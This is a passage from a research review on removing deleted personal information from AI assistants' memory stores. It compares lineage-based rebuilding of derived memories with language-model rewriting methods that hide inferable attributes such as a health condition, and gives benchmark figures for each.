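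The secrets are invented codes. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single direct question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 that used different templates and vocabulary. Assistants that had never seen the code never gave it. The question also never recovered the code when the store held only original messages and no summary, so the leak came from the summary.

Xie and colleagues use the opposite control in their test of requests to forget. They copy each conversation and replace the request with small talk. If the assistant can't give the fact in that copy either, it probably never stored the fact and gets no credit for forgetting. AfterDeleteBench has no such control, so its 68% doesn't show how much the deletion achieved, because Qwen might have given the code no more often with the original message still in place.

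The summaries in this main test join the stored messages word for word, which makes the code easy to find. In a further test, the researchers removed every complete copy and kept the three parts of the code (a region, a word and a number) in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. Three small models from 2024 still reconstructed the whole code in 62–99% of cases. When the researchers dropped the number, no model gave the full code, but the models gave the region in 66–100% of cases. For an attribute such as a home town, the region alone may be more than the user wants to reveal.

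Saleh and colleagues then deleted every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the surviving messages. Recovery fell to zero in every setting they tried. This largely follows from the test's design, since the summaries only joined messages together and a complete log recorded which messages went into each one. The result confirms that the procedure works when the log is complete, but it is weaker evidence about summaries in which a model paraphrases and combines what it read.

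The researchers also found a scoring error that could affect any test of deletion. Two of the models at first scored zero recovery, apparently a perfect result, because the scoring program looked for the answer in a different field from the one the instructions had asked the model to fill in. When the researchers repeated this test and kept the full replies, about three quarters of them contained the complete code.

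*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on paraphrase. When the researchers removed a withdrawn preference from the source text but left the model's summary in place, the agent still acted on the preference in 80% of episodes, though it never repeated the original words. The paper proposes returning to the point just before the agent read the deleted item and rerunning the session without it. If the item arrived at step τ of a session with *T* steps, this takes *T* − τ + 1 steps, so an item that arrived at step 90 of 100 requires repeating 11 steps. The agent should then behave as if it had never read the item, provided that the model's output is reproducible and the agent hasn't already done something irreversible, such as sending an e-mail. Replay suits a single working session better than years of chats, where deleting an early message would mean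 rerunning almost everything.

### What complete removal costs

A summary often draws on dozens of messages, and deleting any one of them makes the whole summary suspect. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much an assistant loses as a result. They had Qwen2.5-7B summarize and extract facts from ten very long conversations totaling 5,953 turns (single messages). They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, among these turns and later asked the system to forget them.

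Their system, LinEra, treats everything the model read as a source of what it wrote. It encrypts each record with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one message's key makes every record derived from that message unreadable, including copies in old backups. The researchers simulated an attacker who holds every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered something about 70 of the 71 secrets. When the researchers gave each record an independent key and destroyed only the forgotten message's key, the attacker still recovered something about 67, because the model had copied the secrets into its summaries and facts. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none. The researchers also tested a less destructive rule that counts only the three most similar records as sources. The attacker could still learn the topic of 13 secrets, so similarity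 is unreliable even for tracing what the model itself wrote.

The cost depends on how many turns each derived memory draws on. If that number is *f* and the user deletes a random share *p* of all turns, the memory survives only if none of its own turns is among them, which has a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

When a user deletes 1% of turns, a memory based on 4 turns has a 96% chance of surviving (0.99⁴), but one based on 100 turns has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). Summaries of whole sessions drew on an average of 182 turns, mostly because the model also read earlier summaries while writing them. When the model extracted facts from four turns at a time and read no earlier memories, each memory drew on an average of 3.8 turns.

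The table shows the loss and its effect on answers. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. It covers only questions whose evidence the user hadn't deleted, and the assistant could consult only its derived memories.

| Memories written from | Turns deleted | Derived memories lost | Score before deletion | Score after deletion | Score after rebuilding |
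|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 1% | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Whole sessions | 10% | 99.6% | 27.8 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Four turns | 1% | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| Four turns | 10% | 32.7% | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Rebuilding the lost memories from the surviving turns restored the scores almost completely. After a 1% deletion, this meant re-summarizing 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor, or rewriting 57 of the short windows. A real user would probably lose less than the table shows, because messages about one topic tend to be in the same few conversations and go into the same summaries.

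Writing memories from a few turns at a time therefore reduces the work of deletion, and in this experiment it also gave better answers. However, the model copied the exact secret into a derived memory for 68 of the 71 secrets this way, compared with 60 when it summarized whole sessions. An assistant that writes memories this way without tracking their sources would leak slightly more.

Existing software isn't designed to rebuild text that drew on a deleted message. Ameur and colleagues added LinEra to mem0, an open-source memory program that shows the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. With LinEra, only 1 of 11 memories survived after the user asked mem0 to forget two of six messages. Without LinEra, mem0 deleted the three memories that matched the request, but the secrets remained in its files, partly because mem0 keeps a history of deleted memories.

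A summary can be rebuilt because it still makes sense with one message missing, but other derived records may depend entirely on the deleted one. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes everything derived from a deleted record out of use and restores only what it can rebuild and check. With a complete log, the system left no outdated records in use, whereas six existing memory systems left 70–94%. But even when the researchers tried every possible repair after a deletion, they could restore only 24.6% of the candidates on a benchmark of tool use and 5.5% on one of long tasks. In the long-task benchmark, stored answers usually needed the deleted record as input. Similarly, if "I live in Paris" is deleted, the assistant's reply to it can't be rebuilt because there is no message left to reply to.

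### Messages with no recorded link

All of these methods need a log from the time the model wrote each record. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems which condense their memories into summaries without tracking the sources have already destroyed the links that a later deletion would follow. According to *MemShift* (2026), even a careful log of what the model read only approximates what a memory depends on. The model may have ignored most of what it read, and a tool that reads the store by another route may leave no entry. ChatGPT can show users some of the sources behind a personalized reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply, so users can't rely on it to find everything a deleted message influenced.

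Even with a perfect log, rebuilding would leave in place what the user said elsewhere. Ameur and colleagues prove that LinEra removes all influence of a forgotten message, but the proof assumes that the user's messages are independent of one another. If someone mentions a door code twice, forgetting one message doesn't remove the code. Deleting "I have type 1 diabetes" also removes none of the cues R1 to R5, however complete the graph is, because they are all the user's own statements. Most of the secrets in MemCut remained after the disclosure and everything derived from it were removed.

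Rebuilding a summary can even bring the deleted attribute back. The model has to read the surviving records together to write the new summary, and it might infer from R1 to R4 that the user has diabetes and save that as a fact. This is a realistic risk because ChatGPT tends to turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnoses. The log would correctly list R1 to R4 as the sources of the new memory and show no connection to the deleted message.

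Ohrimenko illustrates this limit with two messages a user might write on different days: "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to river Seine". DeLLM records what the model read before each reply but can't record what the user had in mind, so its graph has no arrow between the two messages. If the user deletes the first, the second remains. A lower similarity threshold might catch it, along with many messages that have nothing to do with where the user lives. Connecting the Seine to Paris takes knowledge of geography that a log of prompts doesn't contain, so the second message can only be found by judging its content.

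## Rewriting text with one model that infers and another that edits

A language model that can infer Paris from a mention of the Seine can usually also identify the words that led to that guess. *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to rewrite text. One model tries to infer the user's attributes, another edits the words behind those guesses, and the two take turns until the first model can no longer infer the attributes. The paper comes from the same team as *Beyond Memorization*, and many later methods extend its loop or are compared with it.

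### How the loop works

The loop needs a text, a list of attributes to hide and a maximum number of rounds:

```
repeat up to max_rounds times:
    guesses = infer(text, attributes)   # values, reasons, certainty
    if guesses is empty: stop
    text = edit(text, guesses)
return text
```

The instructions for the inferring model describe a guessing game. For each attribute, the model writes out its reasoning, gives three guesses and rates its certainty from 1 (bias alone) to 5 (clear evidence). The editing model receives the text and this reasoning. It must change as little as possible, and it may make details more general but not invent any. For example, it can change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I" or "I", but not to "my wife and I". Some other methods do insert false values. Both models see only the current version of the text, as would someone who reads the store later.

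The loop stops when the inferring model can no longer infer any listed attribute, or after a set number of rounds. The first condition needs a threshold, because a model that must give three guesses always gives three. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) stopped when the certainty fell below 2, when a round left the text unchanged, or after five rounds. Staab and colleagues mention that anyone who knows the true value could instead stop once the guess is wrong. This works poorly for a deleted attribute, because the assistant would have to keep the deleted value to check guesses against it, and a second model might still guess correctly.

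In a hypothetical round on R1 to R4, "health condition" is the only attribute on the list. The inferring model guesses type 1 diabetes from the four records together, with a certainty of 4. Its explanation includes a cue from every record, and the editing model changes all four.

| Record | Before | Reason the model gives | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | wants a fridge in every hotel room for medicine | insulin has to stay cool | wants a fridge in every hotel room |
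| R2 | carries juice on long runs and stops if shaky | juice treats low blood sugar | carries a drink on long runs and stops if unwell |
| R3 | asks for carbohydrate counts in recipes | carbohydrates determine the insulin dose | asks for nutrition information in recipes |
| R4 | sees an eye specialist every year | people with diabetes have regular eye checks | has a yearly check-up |

In the next round, the inferring model guesses a food intolerance with a certainty of 1, and the loop stops. Every record remains in some form, but the assistant may now answer a recipe request with calorie counts when the user needs carbohydrate counts.

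The loop doesn't require anyone to work out the sufficient sets beforehand. In the example, the model named all four cues at once, but it might name only the records behind its current guess. Suppose these records form one sufficient set and the editing model makes them all harmless. The next guess must then come from a set that shares no records with those already broken. Since a cut contains at least one record from each of these separate sets, the number of rounds can't exceed the size of the smallest cut. No secret in MemCut needs more than five deletions, so five rounds would be enough in this ideal case.

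The loop makes unnecessary edits because it changes every record in a set when changing one would be enough. For the four pairs in the earlier example of cuts, it might edit R1 and R2 in one round and R3 and R4 in the next, whereas a cut needs only R1 and R3. Real models also miss some cues and only partly weaken others, so the limit on rounds is a best case.

### Tests on real and synthetic posts

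Staab and colleagues tested the loop mainly on the Reddit profiles from their earlier study. They kept the 426 profiles of at most 1,000 tokens (about 700 words), which have 863 human labels for the same eight attributes. Half of the labels concern sex or location. They got similar results when they repeated the experiments on SynthPAI, a collection of invented Reddit threads, and on 525 short invented conversations.

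The 13 models in the study all predate 2025 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Yi-34B and several versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 1.5, Mistral and Mixtral. The researchers scored each finished text by having GPT-4 try to infer the attributes from it. The main commercial baseline was Microsoft's Azure Language Service, which finds names, places, dates and similar items and replaces them with asterisks. The researchers also tried a program that rewords explicit statements people make about themselves, and a general paraphrasing model called Dipper, which barely reduced the accuracy of the guesses.

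| Version of the real posts | Attributes inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| After Azure | 66.3% |
| After three rounds with GPT-4 | 45.3% |
| After five rounds with GPT-4 | 41.6% |

Showing the editing model the guesses improves protection considerably. When GPT-4 edited without seeing any guesses, five rounds protected the attributes less well than two rounds of the full loop, and the final inference accuracy was about 10 points higher. Larger models edited better than smaller ones, and Llama 3.1 70B nearly matched GPT-4.

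Specific values disappeared faster than general ones. For location, the paper gives the accuracy in percent after each of the first three rounds:

| Level of detail | Azure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 24.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| State | 14.3 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Country | 59.2 | 61.8 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

Inferring a writer's city usually depends on a few distinctive words, which are easy to replace. Many small clues can suggest a writer's country, including vocabulary, prices and the subjects they write about, so hiding it probably takes much heavier editing.

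One of the paper's synthetic examples shows that such cues can remain after repeated edits. A 45-year-old jokes about high school in the late 1980s, and GPT-4's first guess at their age is 43. The first edit removes the decade and turns Madonna into a "pop icon", and the guess drops to 38. The second edit removes the Spice Girls, yet the guess rises to 42, because neon windbreakers and shoulder pads still point to the 1980s. The guess falls to 28 only after a later edit replaces these with "certain fashion choices", and by then the comment has lost most of its humor.

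To measure utility, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how readable each text was and how well it kept its meaning, then averaged these ratings with a measure of word overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, Azure scored 0.76, and the loop with GPT-4 was still above that after five rounds. The researchers also measured each text's similarity to the original by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. With Llama 3.1 70B, the median similarity was 0.93 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.84 after three. Randomly paired comments had a similarity of 0.23.

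Fifty people then rated 200 edited versions of the synthetic texts, half from Azure and half from the first three rounds of the loop with GPT-4. Five people rated each version. The scores below use the median of the five ratings and run from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Azure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same meaning as the original | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
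| Typical of an online post | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Usable in place of the original | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With plain averages instead of medians, the loop's overall usability score drops from 0.93 to 0.80, while Azure's rises from 0.37 to 0.43. Azure's rows of asterisks are also easy to beat on readability. Preserving meaning matters more than readability for an assistant's memory, and the loop's score for meaning falls with every round.

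A test on 1,000 medical exam questions measured usefulness more directly. GPT-4o answered 85.4% of the original questions correctly, 81.4% after one round of editing and 77.6% after two. It could infer 63.1% of the personal attributes after one round and 52.3% after two. With Azure, it answered 81.5% correctly and could infer 64.1% of the attributes, almost the same as after one round of editing, probably because exam questions state details such as the patient's age outright.

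### What the remaining correct guesses mean

GPT-4's accuracy of 41.6% after five rounds overstates the leakage, because some guesses would be right without any cue. More than 80% of its answers at that stage had a certainty of 1 or 2. For sex, only 11 of 216 answers had a certainty of 3 or more. All 11 were correct, as were about two thirds of the other 205. If two thirds of those 205 users were men, answering "male" every time would be as accurate as the low-certainty answers.

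When Staab and colleagues counted only answers with a certainty of at least 3, accuracy fell to 7.7%. That figure probably understates the leakage, since a low-certainty guess can still come from a real cue. Comparing accuracy with a baseline guess for each attribute would give a better estimate than either figure.

After three rounds of the loop, GPT-4 still inferred an attribute with a certainty of 4 or 5 in 23 cases: 10 for sex, 7 for relationship status, 5 for education and 1 for occupation. Nearly all of these texts were about the attribute itself. One user described giving birth, others wrote about dating apps, and students complained about their course load. An assistant's store can contain similar records. An insulin schedule, for example, is no longer useful once it stops revealing diabetes, so deleting it makes more sense than rewriting it.

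### Later tests with stronger models

Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, used the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp both to edit the 525 synthetic conversations and to infer attributes from the edited versions. The loop reduced inference accuracy from 44.4% to 20.6%, but the edited text scored only 5.4 out of 10 for preserving meaning. The researchers attributed much of this loss of meaning to guesses with little or no support in the text. The editing model also acts on these guesses, removing harmless details without improving privacy.

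In an added checking step, a model judges whether the text supports each guess before the editing model sees it. With this step, accuracy was practically unchanged at 20.9%, while the score for meaning rose to 7.8. The step made a bigger difference with the small model Llama 3 8B, raising the score from 3.5 to 7.1 while accuracy rose from 19.5% to 21.3%. Three people reviewed a sample of 200 guesses that two small models made during editing, and the error rates in the paper imply that only about one guess in five was a genuine leak. A loop without this check can therefore damage a store considerably for almost no benefit.

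Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, ran the original loop as a baseline for a small rewriter they had trained. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 edited single comments from SynthPAI, and GLM-5 tried to infer the attributes. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 37% with Gemini or Claude as the editor and to 45% with Qwen3. On a harder set of 500 texts that reveal attributes through context, it fell from 78% to 45–52%. The results for the harder set differ widely by attribute:

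| Attribute | Original (%) | After the loop, three editors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 90.8 | 11.8–16.8 |
| Location | 89.1 | 21.7–22.7 |
| Occupation | 62.4 | 26.5–38.8 |
| Gender | 100 | 57.1–73.8 |
| Relationship status | 90.7 | 66.2–73.3 |
| Education | 83.4 | 66.5–74.4 |
| Age | 91.2 | 71.7–80.0 |
| Income | 52.0 | 52.0–57.3 |

The loop hides places well, but it barely lowers the accuracy of guesses about age and doesn't lower it at all for income. Guessing is easier when an attribute has only a few possible values, which explains part of the difference. Age also affects what people write about and how they write, so replacing a few words doesn't hide it. A health condition could be easy or hard to hide, depending on whether it shows in a few specific habits or throughout the chats.

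Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small models from 2025, so these results don't show how well the best current models would edit. The results still suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem, because the inferring models have improved too.

### Locating the cues more precisely

An editing model may overlook a cue if the inferring model describes its reasoning vaguely. To address this, Yan and colleagues use TRACE, the first part of their TRACE-RPS system, to give the editing model two more kinds of guidance.

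One is a list of words, based on the attention weights inside a language model. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. TRACE finds the words as follows:

1. It gives Llama 2 7B the user's text, followed by a question about the attribute.
2. It reads the attention weights in the model's last layer, at the point just before the answer begins.
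3. It adds up the weights of the tokens that make up each word and keeps the highest-scoring words, 10 for the short conversations and 30 for SynthPAI.

The other is a reasoning chain, in which a model explains step by step how it got from the text to its guess and quotes the words that support each step. The editing model then tries to edit the text so that the reasoning no longer holds.

In one example, a user in Zürich writes about cutting their own hair to save money despite a high income. The reasoning chain includes the stated income, the expensive barbers and the spending on online extras. The attention weights also highlight "swiss", "CH" and the German word "WaldGänger", which help show that the user lives in an expensive country.

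The table compares TRACE with the original loop when GPT-4o infers the attributes. All figures are percentages of correct guesses.

| Text | Editing model | No editing | Original loop | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 525 conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.2 | 39.1 | 28.4 |
| 525 conversations | GPT-4o | 71.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| SynthPAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.6 | 45.9 | 40.7 |
| SynthPAI | GPT-4o | 70.6 | 41.9 | 33.9 |
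| Real Reddit posts | GPT-4o | 78.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 |

On the short conversations, TRACE helped the weaker editing model a lot but didn't help GPT-4o, apparently because a capable model can find the cues in a short text without help. The advantage on SynthPAI and the real posts is more relevant to an assistant's stored text. However, the percentages for the real posts are consistent with a sample of only 70 cases, so the gap there would be 8 answers.

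The two kinds of guidance, the reasoning chain and the word list, contributed about equally. When GPT-3.5 Turbo inferred the attributes from the short conversations, accuracy was 37.1% with neither kind of guidance, 31.4% with only the reasoning chain, 31.6% with only the word list and 26.9% with both. The utility score with GPT-3.5 Turbo also fell, from 91.7 out of 100 for the original loop to 80.8 for TRACE, so some of TRACE's privacy gain may come simply from heavier editing. With GPT-4o, the score fell only from 88.3 to 86.7.

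The second part of the system, RPS, adds a string to the text that makes some models decline to infer the attribute. The cues stay in the text, so RPS doesn't remove the attribute from a store.

### Cues that the inferring model misses

The editing model changes only the cues identified in the inferring model's guesses, so any cue the inferring model misses is likely to survive. If the same model also scores the result, it misses that cue again. Staab and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they compared GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus as the final judge. The three agreed closely for four rounds, but after the fifth, GPT-4 rated its own editing about 4 points too favourably. Weaker judges, such as GPT-3.5, missed considerably more of the remaining leakage.

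Writing style is particularly hard for the loop to remove. Zaman and Garimella attribute part of the leakage in their filtered chats to conversational style. The inferring model may infer an attribute from style without being able to quote a phrase that reveals it, and the editing model is instructed to leave unquoted text unchanged. The short statements in a saved memory probably reveal little through style because the assistant wrote them, but the user's own chat messages reveal much more.

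A model can also infer attributes from information attached to the text. In the example about the 1980s, GPT-4 calculated the age partly from the comment's date, 2014, which the editing model did not change. Chat logs also have dates, and the times of messages could suggest where a user lives.

### Editing one record at a time or the whole store

The invented round worked because the inferring model read R1 to R4 together. If it had read them one at a time, none would have supported a confident guess of diabetes, and the loop would have stopped without changing anything.

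The odds calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose again that 1% of users have the condition, and that the loop edits a text only when the inferred probability reaches 50%. The combined likelihood ratio must then be at least 99. If *k* independent cues have the same ratio *r*, this means

*r*^*k* ≥ 99, or *r* ≥ 99^(1/*k*)

A single record needs a ratio of 99 to trigger an edit. Three records read together need about 4.6 each, and ten need about 1.6 each. Editing record by record would miss ten cues that each make diabetes 20 times more likely, even though together they make it practically certain.

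Experiments support this. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents inferred more attributes as they saw more of a user's activity. Rewriting to hide authorship has the same weakness. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) argues that texts can remain linkable to one author even when each is well disguised, so it selects the rewritten versions of a user's texts jointly. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh edited and scored single comments, so their figures don't show what a user's edited comments reveal together.

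Staab and colleagues edited each profile as a whole, but no profile exceeded 1,000 tokens. An average MemCut conversation is more than 100 times as long. Rewriting a whole conversation in every round would be slow and expensive, and each rewrite could damage records unrelated to the attribute.

To reduce computation, the inferring model could read the whole store and send the editing model only the records it flags. In the example, the editing model would not receive R5. The inferring model would then reread the whole store to check the result. None of these experiments tested this arrangement on a store of realistic length, where the inferring model might miss weak cues among thousands of messages.

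A new record can undo a successful rewrite by revealing the deleted attribute in combination with old records that were harmless until then. If the user later mentions a sensor on their arm, "wants a fridge in every hotel room" becomes informative again. The assistant would have to repeat the inference whenever it saves something that might relate to the deleted attribute.

### Attributes outside the target list

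The loop protects only the attributes on its list. The standard eight attributes don't include health, so with that list the inferring model would look for the user's age or income in R1 to R4 and might never mention diabetes. A deletion request partly solves this by naming the attribute. The assistant should list only the general category, "health condition", because a permanent entry that reads "hide type 1 diabetes" would reveal what the user deleted.

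Duan and colleagues provide some evidence that the loop works for health conditions. They applied it to 885 Reddit posts in which people disclose a health condition, targeting only that condition. With DeepSeek as the editor, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 16.6% within three rounds, and the score for meaning was 7.5 out of 10. The checking step lowered accuracy slightly more, to 14.3%. However, because the posts contain disclosures, the test mostly measures how well the loop removes statements such as "I have type 1 diabetes", and is weaker evidence about indirect cues such as a hotel fridge.

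The best evidence on the length of the list comes from *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could identify speakers from edited interview transcripts. It used 53 real transcripts whose speakers an agent had already identified by searching the web. After the original loop edited the transcripts using its eight attributes, three newer agents still identified 10 to 12 of the speakers. The paper also introduces a version that uses the loop to find risky passages, then rewrites only those. With the same eight attributes and GPT-4.1 as the editor, the agents identified 8 to 14 speakers.

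When a model with web search first added other identifying details to the list for each transcript, the number fell to between 0 and 6. The longer list barely reduced usefulness, which the researchers measured as the share of combined facts about speakers and their views that a reader could still recover. That share fell from 72.7% to 72.0%. For a deleted health condition, the equivalent would be to add related attributes such as medication, diet and medical appointments, since a model could infer the diagnosis from any of them.

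## Deleting a cue, making it vaguer or replacing it with a false one

A rewriter that finds a cue can delete it, make it vaguer or replace it with a false one. The loop of inferring and editing normally allows only the first two. The table applies each edit to R1, "wants a fridge in every hotel room for medicine". The false version hints at a nut allergy, which the user doesn't have.

| Edit | What R1 becomes | What an inferring model can conclude from it | What the assistant can still do |
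|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | Nothing | Book hotels, but without asking for a fridge |
| Broader term | wants a fridge in every hotel room | The user keeps something cold, probably food or drink | Ask for a fridge, without knowing that the user can't do without one |
| False cue | wants a fridge in every hotel room for nut-free food | The user probably has a nut allergy | Ask for a fridge, but perhaps also remove nuts from recipes and warn restaurants |

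Deleting a cue brings its likelihood ratio to 1, and a broader term usually leaves it somewhat above 1. A false cue can push the ratio below 1, so that it counts as evidence against the true value. In the earlier example, three cues of ratio 8 gave an 84% probability of diabetes, and deleting one of them left 39%. If the rewriter instead replaces that cue with one that is eight times less common among people with diabetes than among people without it, the combined ratio is 8 × 8 × 1/8 = 8, and the probability falls to 7%, the same as after deleting two cues. The main advantage of false cues is that they can offset true cues the rewriter has missed.

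Replacing a cue with a false one works best when a person can have only one value of the attribute. Evidence that someone lives in Lyon is evidence that they don't live in Paris, but a nut allergy doesn't rule out diabetes. If R2 to R4 stay as they are, a model may still infer that the user has both conditions.

### Broader wording that is still true

A broader term has to be vague enough to hide the attribute and specific enough to be useful. Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, describe a method called INTACT that searches for this point. It starts with a document in which somebody has already marked the revealing phrases, and treats each phrase as follows:

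1. A language model lists five broader replacements, from the most specific to the most general. For "Catholic", the list starts with "Christian" and ends with "believer in a particular faith".
2. For each replacement, the model reads the whole edited document and makes five guesses at the original phrase.
3. INTACT chooses the most specific replacement for which every guess is wrong. In the paper's example, "monotheist" is safe because the model can no longer guess "Catholic".
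4. If the model can guess the phrase from all five replacements, INTACT uses a label such as LOCATION. Names and identification codes always get a label.

The researchers tested INTACT on 1,268 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, in which law students had marked the phrases. With the small model Mistral 7B, the most specific of the five replacements was safe for 53% of the phrases, and all five failed for about 22%.

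The next table covers 127 of the rulings. To measure utility, the researchers sorted the rulings into groups of similar documents before and after editing and compared the two groupings. A score of 100% means the groupings were identical. To measure privacy, they trained a small model on other parts of the rulings and had it try to match each edited text to the right person. The false substitutes come from Microsoft's Presidio software, which used GPT-3.5 to fill each gap with an invented value of the same type.

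| Edit | Grouping preserved (%) | People identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 30.2 | 11.0 |
| Label | 64.2 | 13.4 |
| False substitute | 66.0 | 11.8 |
| INTACT | 80.0 | 12.6 |
| Always the most specific replacement | 89.9 | 14.2 |

With 127 rulings, each person accounts for 0.8 percentage points, so INTACT exposed only two more people than deletion and one more than the false substitutes. On the full set, its risk was less than one point higher than deletion's. A human rater judged 93% of INTACT's replacements true, compared with 20% of Presidio's. Presidio had changed Turkish, Polish and British defendants into Brazilians, Canadians and Mexicans.

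These results concern identifying people, and INTACT is weaker at hiding attributes. It edits only the marked phrases, and it tests whether a model can guess the original phrase, which is easier to prevent than inferring the attribute. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the sex of patients in medical exam questions. After INTACT edited the questions, the model compared a male patient with a female one and rated the man as more likely to be male 95.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With an editor that also neutralized pronouns and words such as "husband", the figure was 71.9%. INTACT probably didn't edit words like these, and it wouldn't edit "juice" or "carbohydrate" in an assistant's store either.

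INTACT's search would still be useful there if the inferring model read the whole store and guessed the health condition instead of the phrase. For R3, "asks for carbohydrate counts in recipes", the list might begin with "asks for carbohydrate, protein and fat figures" and continue with "asks for nutrition information". The first version is common among people who exercise or watch their weight, and it still gets the user a carbohydrate count. An editing model that went straight to "nutrition information" would lose the count unnecessarily.

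The choice between keeping, blurring and deleting a cue can also depend on what the text is for. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, have a model identify the writer's purpose and then set a limit for each attribute, on a five-step scale from almost unchanged to completely removed. The method keeps or generalizes cues that serve the purpose and removes the rest. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on synthetic Reddit conversations, it reduced correct inferences from 65.0% to 35.3%. The original loop reduced them to about the same level (36.5%) but had a lower utility score (0.79 against 0.92). On the invented threads in SynthPAI, the method preserved more utility than the loop (0.92 against 0.72) but also leaked more (41.0% against 33.4%). R1's purpose is to get a fridge, so this method would keep "fridge" and drop "medicine".

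Replacing a cue with a broader term does not always hide the attribute. *Beyond PII* (2025) tested how well people edit such cues by hand, and it gives the example of a comment that mentions "my wife". When a program changed this to "a family member", ChatGPT still inferred that the writer was married, reasoning that people who mention family are often at an age when marriage is common. Replacing "my wife" with a blank label hid the writer's marital status. Of 124 edited comments that the researchers examined closely, broader terms blocked the inference in 67% of cases, deletions in 63%, and false or irrelevant details in 58%. Only about 12 comments used false or irrelevant details, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a mix of successes and failures, so the figures mainly suggest that no type of edit is reliably better when people do it by hand.

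At the other extreme, a broad term can make a memory too vague to be useful. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of errors in memory systems, found that the program Mem0 did this by accident. Mem0 had correctly stored that a user had opened a car maintenance shop, but then rewrote the memory as the user having opened a shop, which was a dream and a lot of hard work. The assistant could no longer say what kind of shop it was.

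### How IncogniText rewrites toward a wrong value

The best-known method for inserting false cues comes from researchers at Huawei. Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024), in *IncogniText*, argue that it is more effective to mislead an inferring model than to remove the evidence it uses. For each attribute, their method works as follows:

1. The user chooses a wrong target value, or the program picks one at random. If the user has a middle income, the target might be a low income.
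2. A model tries to infer the true value from the text and writes out its reasons.
3. If it succeeds, an editing model receives the text, the reasons, the true value and the target. It rewrites the text as if someone with the target value had written it, and leaves everything unrelated to the attribute alone.
4. The first model reads the new version, and the process repeats until its guess is wrong or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds.

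The editing model can work without the true value, but the program needs it to determine when to stop, so an assistant would have to keep a deleted value until the editing ends.

The tests covered age, gender, occupation, education, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location. They used the 525 synthetic conversations that Staab and colleagues had published, plus 196 real Reddit comments in which people disclosed up to five of these attributes. Microsoft's Phi-3-small inferred the attributes from the finished texts. The utility score averages a model's ratings for readability, meaning and the absence of invented information.

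| Text | Method and editing model | Correct inferences (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | No editing | 71.2 | 100 |
| Conversations | Original loop, Phi-3-small | 43.2 | 98.8 |
| Conversations | IncogniText, Phi-3-small | 7.2 | 92.2 |
| Conversations | IncogniText, Llama 3 70B | 13.5 | 92.2 |
| Real comments | No editing | 73.0 | 100 |
| Real comments | Original loop, Phi-3-small | 40.8 | 98.0 |
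| Real comments | IncogniText, Phi-3-small | 12.8 | 87.5 |

The false target accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Adding IncogniText's stopping rule to the original loop lowered accuracy on the conversations from 43.2% to 36.0%. Adding a false target lowered it to 9.5%, and also giving the editing model the true value lowered it further to 7.2%. IncogniText also needed fewer rounds, 1.3 on average instead of 1.9.

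The 7.2% figure makes the editing look more effective than it is, because Phi-3-small edited the texts, checked them during editing and then scored them. When three other models did the editing, 13.5% to 15.4% of the inferences were correct. All of these models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards.

Duan and colleagues later ran IncogniText with Llama 3 8B as the editor and the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the model making the inferences. They compared it with the original loop, with and without their checking step. The table gives the share of correct inferences and the share of texts in which the editor invented nothing.

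| Method | Conversations: correct (%) | Conversations: nothing invented (%) | Health posts: correct (%) | Health posts: nothing invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 44.4 | 100 | 49.4 | 100 |
| Original loop | 19.5 | 94.2 | 15.9 | 95.5 |
| Loop with checking | 21.3 | 94.8 | 11.4 | 91.3 |
| IncogniText | 12.3 | 34.7 | 12.8 | 62.3 |

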